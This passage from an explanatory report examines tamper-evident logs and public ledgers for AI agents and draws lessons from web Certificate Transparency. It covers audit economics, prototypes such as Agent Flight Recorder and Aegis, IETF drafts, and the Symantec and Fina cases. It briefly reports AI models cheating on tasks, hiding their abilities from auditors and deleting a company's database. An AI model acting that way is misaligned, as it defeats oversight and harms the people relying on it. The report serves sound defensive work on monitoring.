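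If the watchers are identical and cannot coordinate, each reports with some probability that leaves the others indifferent between reporting and waiting. Reporting brings *b* − *c* for certain. Waiting brings *b* unless all the other *N* − 1 watchers also stay silent. The two are equal when the probability that all the others stay silent is *c*/*b*, so each watcher stays silent with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)), and nobody reports with probability (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). For a cost one tenth of the benefit, the results are:

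| Watchers | Chance that a given watcher reports | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

The chance that nobody reports approaches 10% as the crowd grows, a modest failure rate that would be lower if reporting were easier. Real watchers also differ, and one enthusiast who enjoys the work can report when nobody else would. A ledger does worse when a harm is so remote from its readers that *b* is smaller than *c* for all of them, because then nobody reports it, however large the crowd.

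A bounty lowers the cost of reporting. If every reporter received half of *c*, the chance that none of ten watchers reports would fall from 7.7% to 3.6%, and a payment above *c* would make reporting worthwhile regardless of what others did. Bounties that go only to the first reporter, as some do for stolen cryptocurrency, motivate each watcher less, because a watcher may do the work and get nothing. Such bounties also attract careless reports unless there is a penalty for false ones.

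Assigning duties removes the dilemma. If a hundred volunteers each take responsibility for one hundredth of the ledger, each is in the position of the lone watcher in the first row, and everyone can tell whose section went unread. The arrangement fails if a volunteer drops out, so it needs a replacement rota or some overlap between sections, which brings back a little of the dilemma.

### More alerts than anyone can read

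The volunteer's dilemma assumes that everyone has already noticed the harmful entry. Finding it may be the harder part. Suppose a ledger holds a million entries, of which 100 are harmful, and a program flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It raises 90 genuine alerts and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its alerts are genuine. At five minutes each, volunteers would need about 840 hours to check them all, or more than nine hours for each harmful entry found.

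Catching all 100 harmful entries would barely change that proportion, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of cheating on tasks and about 80% of those in which a model hid its abilities. On a million transcripts, that rate would mean about 50,000 false alarms. Hall and Thompson consider such auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not feasible where it is important to catch nearly every case.

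AI auditors also cost money that volunteers may not have. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on AI use while examining the Hugging Face incident, which had left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million fragments of files from the agents' message board. Selective checking is cheaper. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that running audits only when certain conditions were met reduced the amount of text the auditing model processed by 82% and 86% in two simulated systems, with the same detection results.

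Offenders who adapt make the overload worse. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that can pay to redesign its scheme after being caught and penalised, so that the regulator has to detect it again. Depending on the costs, the firm complies from the start, offends until the regulator detects the scheme and then stops, or keeps redesigning indefinitely.

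A little more monitoring may achieve nothing. Suppose a scam earns $1,000 a day, each detection brings a $2,000 penalty, and a redesign costs $5,000 and takes no time. If detection takes ten days, each new version earns $10,000 and costs $7,000, so the scammer keeps redesigning. If monitors cut the delay to eight days, each new version still makes a $1,000 profit. Victims lose as much as before, while the monitors handle 30 cases in 240 days instead of 24. If the delay falls below seven days, redesigning is no longer profitable and the scam ends after the first detection. If it falls below two days, the scam isn't worth starting because the penalty exceeds the earnings.

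Jin and colleagues call the unproductive middle range "congestion". Their threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper. When people with limited time must review each alert, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* extends the argument from competition law to phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where the law is clearer and evasion is widespread. A volunteer project could therefore double its alerts and exhaust its members without reducing fraud if its detection delay stays above the threshold.

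### Quantities that theory leaves open

The models predict the direction of an effect under stated assumptions, but calculating its size requires knowing what offenders gain and how likely they think punishment is. Operators may not know how many people read a ledger. It is also optimistic to assume that a check will establish the facts. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies but leaves unreliable or partial verification for future work.

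AI models also may not respond to penalties as the theory assumes. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a threat of review deterred one model, while simply stating the rule worked on all of them. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, found that the most effective form of oversight for AI pricing agents varied by model.

A fall in detections on a live ledger could come from better behaviour, better concealment or fewer readers, so counting detections would not show whether the ledger deters misuse. Planting harmless test entries that resemble misuse would show what share of them readers find and how long they take, but not how much real misuse never reaches the ledger.

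## Logs built for AI agents: designs and test results

Developers built and tested several tamper-evident logs for AI agents in 2026. Their results suggest that recording an agent's actions takes very little time or money. Capturing everything the agent does is harder, and so is finding someone other than the operator to vouch for the record. Few of the designs let the public read the logs.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

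Bindschaedler and colleagues published the most thoroughly described of these systems, Agent Flight Recorder, in September 2026. The program is about 1,500 lines long. It sits between an agent and its tools and records each tool use in an entry with eight fields. The last column below shows a hypothetical entry for the deletion of PocketOS's database.

| Field | What it holds | Possible entry for PocketOS |
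|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed | Delete a storage volume |
| Policy evaluation | Which automatic rules checked the proposal, and their verdicts | No rule applied |
| Human approval | Who approved it and what they were shown | Nobody |
| Execution | The exact command sent | The request to Railway |
| Effects | What changed or came back | Volume deleted |
| Context provenance | Documents and earlier results the agent used, and whether it was working in a test or live system | A task in the test environment |
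| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | The version of Cursor |
| Delegation provenance | Any other agent that asked for the work | None |

The recorder deliberately omits the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues think reasoning traces vary too much between models to serve as a stable record, and note that model providers may forbid customers from logging them. An investigator would learn that nobody had approved the deletion, but not why the agent attempted it.

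The program encrypts the full entry and stores it separately. The hash chain holds only a short record with the entry's hash and a few readable details, such as the tool's name and the time. After every 100 entries (adjustable), the program builds a Merkle tree over the batch, hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's result, and publishes the new 32-byte hash on a blockchain. *Anchoring* means publishing a log's root somewhere the log's operator cannot change it. Each anchor depends on the one before, so the operator cannot drop a whole batch without detection.

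To check an entry, an outsider does the following:

1. Get the short record and its Merkle proof from the operator, and calculate the batch's hash.
2. Compare the result with the hash on the blockchain.
3. Check that this anchor links correctly to the previous one.

These steps show that the entry is unaltered without revealing what it says. If the operator also provides the entry's key, the outsider can decrypt the entry and check that its content matches the hash. Anyone can read the blockchain, but outsiders depend on the operator for everything else, so if the operator loses or withholds the entries, the anchors prove only that a log once existed.

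### Speed and tampering tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions of the recorder, each adding one layer to the version before it. They measured speed on 10,000 invented tool calls. For the tampering tests, they altered a log of the same length at ten positions, including the last two, and then ran the checking program on it. In the table, "fork" means a split view.

| Version | Median time per entry (microseconds) | Edits and deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected |
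|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the eight fields | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 49 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 48 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The protection adds about 27 microseconds per entry, because a plain log already takes 20 of the 48 that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe as added time. Either figure is trivial compared with the seconds a language model takes to choose its next action. About one entry in a hundred takes about 30 milliseconds, because the program then has to close the batch and sign a blockchain transaction. A finished product could do this in the background. Each entry takes up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in the plain log.

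Only one of these tests used data from a real agent. It replayed five recordings of a coding agent, with 38 actions in total, and the full system took about 14 microseconds longer per action than a plain log.

The perfect detection scores confirm that the program works as the mathematics implies, but they can't be used to predict how much real tampering anyone would notice. In the middle rows, the tamperer changes an entry but leaves the stored hashes alone. An operator that also recalculated the hashes would pass the checks in both versions. Each attack was also run only once, and the log was always checked afterward.

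In another test, more relevant to the work of monitors, the researchers planted failures in simulated logs and searched for them. A text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. The researchers chose the questions themselves, and a mature commercial logging tool would have been a stronger comparison than plain text. Labelled fields could still save a volunteer facing thousands of entries more effort than any of the cryptography, but the recorder encrypts most of these fields, so volunteers could not use them.

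### What anchoring costs

Each anchor used about 91,800 units of "gas", the measure of work for which Ethereum and similar blockchains charge. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured this on a test network and then assumed prices. At their assumed prices, one anchor costs $6.89 on Ethereum itself and about a quarter of a cent on a secondary chain, which processes transactions in bulk and settles them on Ethereum. The number of anchors, and hence the bill, depends on the size of the batches. For 100,000 entries the costs are:

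| Entries per batch | Exposure window | Anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a secondary chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 100 | $689 | $0.23 |

The exposure window is the longest time a new entry waits for an anchor. The figures assume one action per second. An agent that acts once a minute would take an hour and 40 minutes to fill a batch of 100, so a sensible operator would also anchor at fixed times. Even the shortest window in the table is longer than the nine seconds it took for PocketOS to lose its database.

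Many secondary chains rely on a single service to order transactions. If that service goes down, new entries stay exposed for longer, but anchors already published aren't affected.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare blockchains with three alternatives. An operator can sign a hash of its log and send it to others (a signed digest), submit the hash to a transparency log run by someone else, or pay a timestamp authority to sign the hash together with the time.

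| Method | What outsiders have to trust | What the parties must agree on beforehand | Does the proof outlast the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The signing key | Whose key counts | If others received it |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use | If others hold copies |
| Timestamp authority | The authority | Which authority to use | If others hold copies |
| Blockchain | That the chain keeps running | Nothing | The published hash does |

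The researchers based this comparison on reasoning and tested only their own method. The table slightly overstates the blockchain's advantages, because outsiders still need the operator to tell them by some other route which blockchain account it uses, and an operator with two accounts could keep two logs. It also understates the case for transparency logs, since independent witnesses of the kind Valsorda's directory uses reduce the need to trust the log's operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that parties who already agree on an auditor may find a transparency log or timestamp authority cheaper and simpler. Blockchains suit disputes between strangers, such as volunteers who read a public ledger and the operators they watch.

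### Evidence from other prototypes

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, describes Aegis, a gate that examines each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The gate signs and hash-chains a record of every decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, far longer than the Flight Recorder's, because the gate also scans the call for danger and sends it to a separate program for a verdict.

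The same paper argues that current agents badly need this, but its evidence is indirect. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which looked for security flaws rather than missing logs, produced 617 findings, 44% of them critical. Most concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it.

Nian and colleagues also tested what investigators can recover without a log. Their method hides a faint statistical pattern in each agent's text, so that someone with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. After the researchers removed every identifying label, correct attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, too low to assign blame. All three studies used tools built by their own researchers, and none followed a real incident from log to verdict.

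*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) candidly describes how software for logging agents' actions fails. The software it presents, also called NovaFabric, packs each agent run into a signed file of about 76 kilobytes. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested it on an agent that had to decide whether a piece of software was ready for release, running ten scenarios ten times each. NovaFabric recorded all the model calls and tool calls he expected from the scenarios, and it rejected all three kinds of tampering he tried: changing a field, removing the seal and altering the timestamp.

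An earlier version of NovaFabric recorded no network calls, file changes or human approvals in any run, and gave no error message. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the gap only because he had listed in advance what each scenario's record should contain. After the repair, the average record held 65% of the kinds of evidence on his list. Most of the missing evidence was of kinds that NovaFabric cannot yet capture, including programs started from the command line, one of the main ways agents act.

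A similar problem occurred in a test of the server, which accepted 41,774 uploads and reported success each time but wrote nothing to its index because the index database had no tables. The files themselves survived. In both cases the signatures were valid and the system appeared to be working, so a volunteer who checked only the hashes would have found nothing wrong.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) call this problem "Integrity is not coverage" in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* They grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it would withstand. An agent's own account gets 0, logs that its provider could alter get 1, and a Merkle tree with outside witnesses gets 2. Only records made inside attested hardware get 3. But a hash of half a document can still earn the top grade. They cite a provider that took readings from 3,413 public web addresses and excluded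 82 because it might have captured only part of the page. In 74 of those, the copy stopped exactly at the software's size limit. They therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out.

### Blocking and recording

Stopping a harmful action is better for the victim than recording it, and no log would have saved PocketOS's data, so some critics conclude that effort should go into gates like Aegis. Nian and colleagues agree that blocking matters a great deal, but answer that someone will still want to know why the gate stopped one action, what happened after it allowed another, and who overrode it. Aegis writes its records as it checks each call, so an operator that installs the gate gets the log with almost no extra work.

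Gates also block harmless calls. At the false-alarm rate in the Aegis test, an agent making 10,000 harmless calls a day would be stopped 120 times, and its operator would be tempted to loosen the rules. A log would show when the operator did so. It would also preserve evidence of harmful actions that the rules did not anticipate, which cannot be measured by a test with 48 prepared attacks.

This is a good argument for keeping a log, but not for publishing it, since an operator can learn from its gate's mistakes with a private record. Outside readers help when the operator has a reason to hide what the record shows, or when the people harmed have no other way to find out.

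### Receipts from the other side

Most of these logs come from software that the operator controls. A second record from someone else would be a useful check. *Auditable Agents* and the Flight Recorder both look mainly at the agent's side, while *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign a receipt for it. In the case of a $500 payment, such a receipt could work as follows:

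1. The agent asks a bank to make the payment.
2. The bank carries out the request and writes a receipt with the time, the result and a hash of the request.
3. The bank signs the receipt with its own key, sends it to the operator and keeps a copy.

When a bank signs a receipt for an agent's payment, the agent's operator cannot forge the bank's signature. If the operator deletes the payment from its own log, or never logs it, the bank's copy of the receipt reveals the omission. A receipt signed by the agent, or by a gateway on the operator's premises, doesn't give this protection, because an operator that controls the signing key can sign anything.

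*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) says that an operator that describes its logs as complete should have to compare them with a record the agent did not write. Receipts could help to meet this standard, but the comparison cannot reveal events that neither record covers. A receipt also exists only if the action reaches another party, so an agent that deletes files on its operator's own computer leaves none.

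Tests of receiver-signed receipts are at an early stage. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) describes an experiment that gave the checking program 1,600 faulty cases. In 700 of them the signature was valid but the receipt did not match the message, the receiver or the rules in force, and the program rejected every one for the intended reason. The messages were synthetic, and each went through a single receiving gateway. The paper also notes that a message's presence in a log does not prove that the receiver accepted it, a distinction that matters in disputes.

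*Notarized Agents* keeps its receipts confidential. The AgentBound system in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is more open because the public can rerun its checks. The agent signs a record of each action, then a separate enforcement service checks the action against the rules and adds a signature that covers the agent's. If one company runs both the agent and the service, the second signature adds little assurance.

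### The 2026 internet drafts

Different companies' logs will be hard to compare unless they share a format. Several people proposed one in 2026 through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Anyone may submit an individual draft, and its publication does not mean the IETF endorses it. Drafts expire after six months unless renewed, and the versions discussed here had expiry dates between 29 September and 27 November 2026.

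The broadest draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), would have the user, the agent and the outside service each record their own part in an action, with a shared reference number connecting the records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) and *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026) propose simpler formats that one operator could adopt alone. A fourth draft, *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), covers agents' identities instead of their actions.

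| Draft | What it logs | Who signs | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission | An auditing service separate from the agent | Authorised auditors |
| Sharif | Tool calls, decisions, delegations and errors, with inputs and outputs as hashes | The agent's key, optionally | Whoever the operator allows |
| Dembowski | Tool calls, model calls and decisions, including blocked actions | The agent's key | Whoever the operator allows |
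| Hood | The creation, suspension, reinstatement, retirement and revocation of an agent's identity | The platform that issued the identity | Anyone |

Only Hood's log is public by design, and it would not show a volunteer what any agent had done. It could still help with attribution. If an agent's identifier appeared beside a suspicious payment, the log would show which platform had issued the identifier and whether it was still valid. Hood stresses that an agent cannot forge its own history, because it does not hold the platform's signing key. The platform could still create a split view, and Hood leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version.

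Dembowski says in his introduction that neither the agent nor its operator can alter a record undetected. In the security section, however, he concedes that anyone with the signing key and access to the file can rewrite the entire chain. An operator normally has both. He recommends publishing hashes elsewhere or having a separate service also sign each receipt, and either addition would make his original claim reasonable.

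Kuehlewind and Birkholz avoid this problem by relying on several record-keepers. They acknowledge that their design fails if an outside service refuses to record what it saw or if all the parties collude. It also requires the most from its users, because every service an agent visits would have to take part.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites a fifth draft, which has more standing because an IETF working group has adopted it. The draft requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Its minimum fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient, so a log that met the minimum could show that an agent had sent money but not to whom.

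### A public registry: ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. According to *AgentValve* (2026), its contracts have been running on Ethereum since January 2026. One registry gives each agent an identity, another collects feedback about agents, and a third lets an agent ask others to verify its work. A customer choosing between two unknown agents could look them up before paying one.

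*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) summarises two studies of the registries. Xiong and colleagues found that many registrations were placeholders rather than working agents. Mafrur and Khusumanegara found many registrations but little activity, with good evidence for only a small group of agents.

The feedback is even weaker. *AgentValve* reports that on the three blockchains Xiong and colleagues measured, more than 98% of feedback records included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Nothing in such a record shows that the reviewer ever used the agent. Posting one costs a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Chain, so one person could post a thousand fake reviews from different accounts for about $55 on Ethereum or $4.20 on BNB Chain.

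*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) concludes that the feedback registry offers none of the guarantees that a measure of trust requires. The standard's designers expected people to use third-party services that rate reviewers and filter out fake ones, instead of relying on a raw average, but no such services exist yet.

Requiring a receipt from the customer's payment would make fake reviews harder to post, although an operator could still pay itself. Because the registry was open, researchers could measure the lack of evidence across three blockchains without asking any company for access, which they could not have done with private ratings.

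### Law and official guidance

Designers of agent logs cite the European Union's AI Act more than any other law. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants, so many agents fall outside it. The logs are supposed to help identify risks and let providers and users monitor a system after its release, but the article does not require anyone to publish them.

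Designers disagree about whether Article 12 requires cryptographic protection for logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that it prescribes neither cryptographic protection nor a blockchain, while Hood writes that it calls for cryptographically verifiable provenance. The article's wording supports Bindschaedler and colleagues, so an ordinary log that its keeper could edit may satisfy it.

The date when Article 12 starts to apply has also been in doubt. Sharif, writing in March 2026, gave it as 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk duties until as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Ghanem and Al-Bander, writing in October 2026, refer to the Act "as amended", so Sharif's date may no longer be correct.

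International guidance for agents is likewise written for official or contracted readers. It came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government bodies that Singapore hosted in May 2026, and it has contributors from 13 countries. Under the guidance, "authorised parties" should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did. Those who build agents are expected to log the agents' inputs, tool use and results, and those who deploy them are expected to protect the logs from tampering. The guidance also warns that logs can contain sensitive data and become targets for attackers.

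OpenAI's earlier advice on governing agents proposes something closer to a ledger for ordinary people: a list showing each user the actions their agent has taken. Users could then check the agent's work without approving every step. They know what they asked for, so they can recognise mistakes that a stranger would miss. But each user would see only their own agent's actions, so if someone ran a thousand fraudulent agents, the list would be visible to that person and not to the victims.

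## Web certificates: a public log in use for over a decade

Many outsiders have read the logs of web certificates for more than a decade, while prototype logs for AI agents have had few outside readers so far. The history of the certificate logs shows how quickly outsiders find a bad entry and what happens afterward.

A web certificate ties a domain name to a public key so that a browser can check it has reached the real website. A *certificate authority* signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities and generally accept any of them for any domain, so an impostor has to deceive or break into only one. In 2011, intruders hacked DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The hack motivated Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance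 of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). This system puts certificates on public record so that somebody can object to a false one, but it does not stop an authority from signing one.

### How the logs became nearly complete

Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring service Cert Spotter, sets out the process in alt-c's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025):

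1. The authority prepares a *precertificate* with the details of the certificate it intends to issue.
2. It submits the precertificate to several public logs.
3. Each log returns a signed receipt. In the original design, this is a promise to add the entry soon, conventionally within 24 hours.
4. The authority puts the receipts into the final certificate and gives it to the website.
5. A visitor's browser checks the receipts. If there are too few from logs it recognises, it shows an error page instead of the website.

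Monitors download the logs and search them for certificates, either for their own domains or on behalf of others. The logs are Merkle trees, so anyone can also check that old entries are still there and unchanged.

The logs are nearly complete because the main browsers reject certificates that authorities haven't logged. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two logs for certificates lasting up to 180 days and from three for longer ones, and the logs must have at least two different operators. A false certificate can also get receipts, because logs record certificates without checking that they are genuine, but an impostor has to leave public evidence before the certificate will work in Chrome.

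Few authorities logged their certificates before browsers required it. In *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) found that the early logs held mainly certificates from Google and Go Daddy. In 2016, Google announced that Chrome would require logging from October 2017, but logging remained fairly limited. Google then set a new deadline of April 2018, and logging jumped in the final weeks before it. Let's Encrypt alone began adding more than two million precertificates a day in March. By 18 May, 69% of the 42.8 million certificates that Scheitle and colleagues found on web servers contained receipts. Older certificates, which the rule did not cover, were still in use.

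Some gaps remain. Chrome's rule exempts authorities that a company sets up for its own computers, and a copy of Chrome that has gone 70 days without updates stops checking. Much other software never checks at all. Authorities could also issue unlogged certificates to customers who wanted secrecy and did not need browsers to accept them. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) narrowed this gap by requiring authorities on Chrome's list, from 15 June 2026, to enter every precertificate in at least one log before issuing the certificate. Two weeks before that date, DigiCert, a large authority, stopped letting customers opt out of logging.

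Strict enforcement can also hurt honest websites. In December 2025, Ayer listed 16 authorities whose certificates some or all mainstream browsers rejected, mostly because the authorities had used logs that not every browser recognised yet. He found the problem within days of the log change that caused it. A week after he published his findings, only five authorities had fixed their systems.

### Symantec's loss of trust

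In the logs' best-known success, Google found a precertificate for google.com that it had not requested. Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued it on 14 September 2015. Google announced the discovery on 18 September (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). By then Chrome was blocking the certificate's key, and the precertificate, which was valid for only a day, had expired. Symantec said it came from an internal test. The precertificate was in the logs because Chrome already required logging for certificates that involve extra identity checks.

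Symantec first disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, wrote that Google then found several more questionable ones in the logs with "a few minutes of work". On 12 October, after another audit, Symantec disclosed another 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list kept by the maker of Firefox, dates the practice to April 2009, more than six years before the logs exposed it. For most of that time, Symantec did not have to log its certificates. Google ordered it to log all of them from June 2016.

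Ayer, an outsider, made the next discovery. On 19 January 2017, he published about 270 suspicious certificates that he had found in the logs. They came from several authorities, and all contained the word "test" or "example". *Issue T*, an account of the affair, states that 127 came from Symantec's authorities and that CrossCert, a Korean partner company, had issued all of those. Symantec relied on audits to supervise such partners, but CrossCert had reduced the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec did not notice until it investigated Ayer's findings.

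Google wrote in March that the number of certificates in question had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. That is roughly how many Symantec's four partners had issued in total, going by Mozilla's figures of over 10,000 for CrossCert and over 20,000 for the other three. Mozilla describes only the 127 as confirmed cases. For many of the others, it was unclear whether the partner had checked the applicant properly, and the partners' own records were poor evidence of that. The public logs could not settle it because they contain certificates but no record of the checks.

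Attribution was also incomplete. A Symantec authority had signed the certificates, so Symantec was clearly answerable for them. But nothing in them identified CrossCert, and the public learned of its role only because Symantec investigated. The request that deleted PocketOS's data had the same weakness, because it identified only the customer's account.

Browser makers imposed the penalty slowly. Symantec had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid in January 2015, so an immediate ban would have cut visitors off from a large part of the web. Google and Mozilla agreed instead to withdraw trust in stages. Chrome 66, scheduled for April 2018, rejected certificates issued before June 2016, and Chrome 70 rejected the rest. Mozilla planned its final step for October 2018, 21 months after Ayer's post. Website owners had to replace certificates they had bought in good faith, and some complained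 about this in the public discussion of Google's plan.

The case is weaker evidence of deterrence than of detection. After the exposure in 2015, Symantec issued six more unauthorised test certificates in March 2016, and the problems at CrossCert continued until January 2017. Symantec seems to have been careless rather than taking a calculated risk, and the threat of exposure does less to prevent carelessness. Although Ayer could show the public what had happened, only browser makers could take away Symantec's business.

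### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina CA, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare runs a service at that address that millions of devices use to look up the numeric addresses of websites. If a device trusted Fina, anyone who held the key to one of the certificates and could intercept the device's traffic could have posed as the service. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone did, but it could not have seen some kinds of interception. Fina told Cloudflare that it had entered the wrong addresses while testing its system.

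All twelve certificates were in public logs. Fina had revoked nine itself, five within 33 minutes of issue. The earliest public objection in Cloudflare's timeline is a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Three certificates were still valid then, and the oldest had been in circulation for 99 days.

Cloudflare took two more days to react. It received reports through its programme for reporting security flaws on 2 and 3 September, but its staff misjudged both. They acted after seeing a message on a public mailing list, where *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) set out the three valid certificates and the rules they appeared to break. The remedy was much faster than the detection. Microsoft, whose list of trusted authorities included Fina, began blocking the certificates about ten and a half hours after Cloudflare's staff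 saw the message, and Fina had revoked the last of them within 20 hours.

Cloudflare was unusually well equipped to notice, since it operates certificate logs and runs a monitor that alerts its customers to unauthorised certificates. It gives three reasons for missing the ones that affected it. The monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numeric addresses. Cloudflare manages so many domains that its staff could not review every new certificate by hand, and it had not built adequate filters. It had not switched on the monitor's alerts for all its domains because the alerts were so noisy.

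Cloudflare also calls the detection lucky. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, so Fina had no reason under their rules to log its certificates, and most software that uses the 1.1.1.1 service does not check for receipts. If Fina had not logged its test certificates, they would have been just as dangerous to the devices that trusted Fina, but monitors would not have found them.

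By the day after Zhang drew attention to Fina, other readers of the mailing list had found additional suspicious certificates. One was for an address assigned to Oracle, others were for addresses that exist only inside private networks, and some contained domain names with spaces. All of these certificates were public before Zhang's message. Knowing which authority to examine evidently made the search much easier, so the first report on an agent ledger might also be harder to get than later ones.

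### How much monitors miss

Most website owners rely on search services instead of reading the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) report in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* that in 2018 even the smallest set of logs a monitor needed to follow grew by about five million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. They asked five search services for the certificates of 6,000 websites and compared the results, which covered about three million certificates. No service returned a complete set for every website. For some sites, even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete.

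*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that services in the earlier experiments missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates. The upper end may be unfair to some of the services. Ayer (2023) replied in *Reliability of Monitors* that the experimenters had misused Cert Spotter, one of the services they tested.

Sun and colleagues also built a program called a *watcher*, which sends the same query to several monitors and compares their answers. In a 52-day trial in early 2020 and some follow-up experiments, it found 14 likely faults in six services. One service's domain search was case-sensitive, so it could miss certificates that were in the logs. An attacker who knew of such a fault could design a certificate to exploit it. Sun and colleagues reported the faults to the services' operators.

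These tests are too old to show how reliable the services are now, and the amount of data has grown since. Sun and colleagues cite about 15 million new records a day in 2022, and Ayer's company held a 51-terabyte copy of the logs by December 2025. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) considers a website owner who hires a monitor that fails to raise the alarm, and analyses a design in which receipts can prove that the monitor was at fault. Owners could then test their monitor at random or use several monitors to check one another. Volunteers who searched an agent ledger through somebody else's tool would face the same difficulty, since an empty result could mean that nothing was wrong or that the tool had missed a problem.

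### Decoy names and faster readers

Scheitle and colleagues tested who else was reading the logs. In April 2018, they invented 11 web addresses, each with a random 12-character name that nobody could guess, and obtained certificates for them. They published the names nowhere else, so any stranger who looked one up soon afterwards had almost certainly found it in the logs.

The first lookups came between 73 seconds and about three minutes after each certificate appeared. For nine of the names, a stranger's computer tried to connect to the server within about one to two hours. One machine, on a network with a reputation for ignoring abuse complaints, tested 30 entry points on the researchers' servers, probably looking for a weakness. None of the connecting machines identified itself the way legitimate researchers usually do.

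Some of the early readers may have been harmless. One of the networks belonged to a division of Spamhaus, which supplies information about online threats, and a lookup does no damage by itself. The experiment was small and is now old, but it shows that people were already monitoring the logs automatically and that at least one of them probably had bad intentions.

Finding computers to probe is easier than spotting a bad certificate, which explains the contrast with the 18 months it took for anyone to object to Fina's certificates. Almost any new name is useful to someone looking for computers to probe, and a program can try every one without deciding whether its certificate is genuine, while a defender has to recognise the rare certificate that nobody authorised. An agent ledger could create the same imbalance if its entries showed outsiders which systems an agent had access to.

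Defenders can automate some searches too. Scheitle and colleagues searched the logs for domain names that imitated Apple, PayPal, Microsoft, Google and eBay, and found more than 126,000 likely phishing sites. The certificate authorities may have followed the rules in every case, because a fraudster can control a misleading name. The logs were built to expose false certificates, but anyone with a list of well-known brands could also search them for fraud.

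### The logs in 2025 and 2026

Running a log became expensive as the web adopted certificates. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that the logs run by Let's Encrypt cost nearly a million dollars a year, mainly because they kept their entries in large databases. Readers who tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded it. Some operators limited downloads to prevent this, which made their logs slower to read and less useful for catching false certificates quickly. Several important logs had also failed to add entries within the promised 24 hours.

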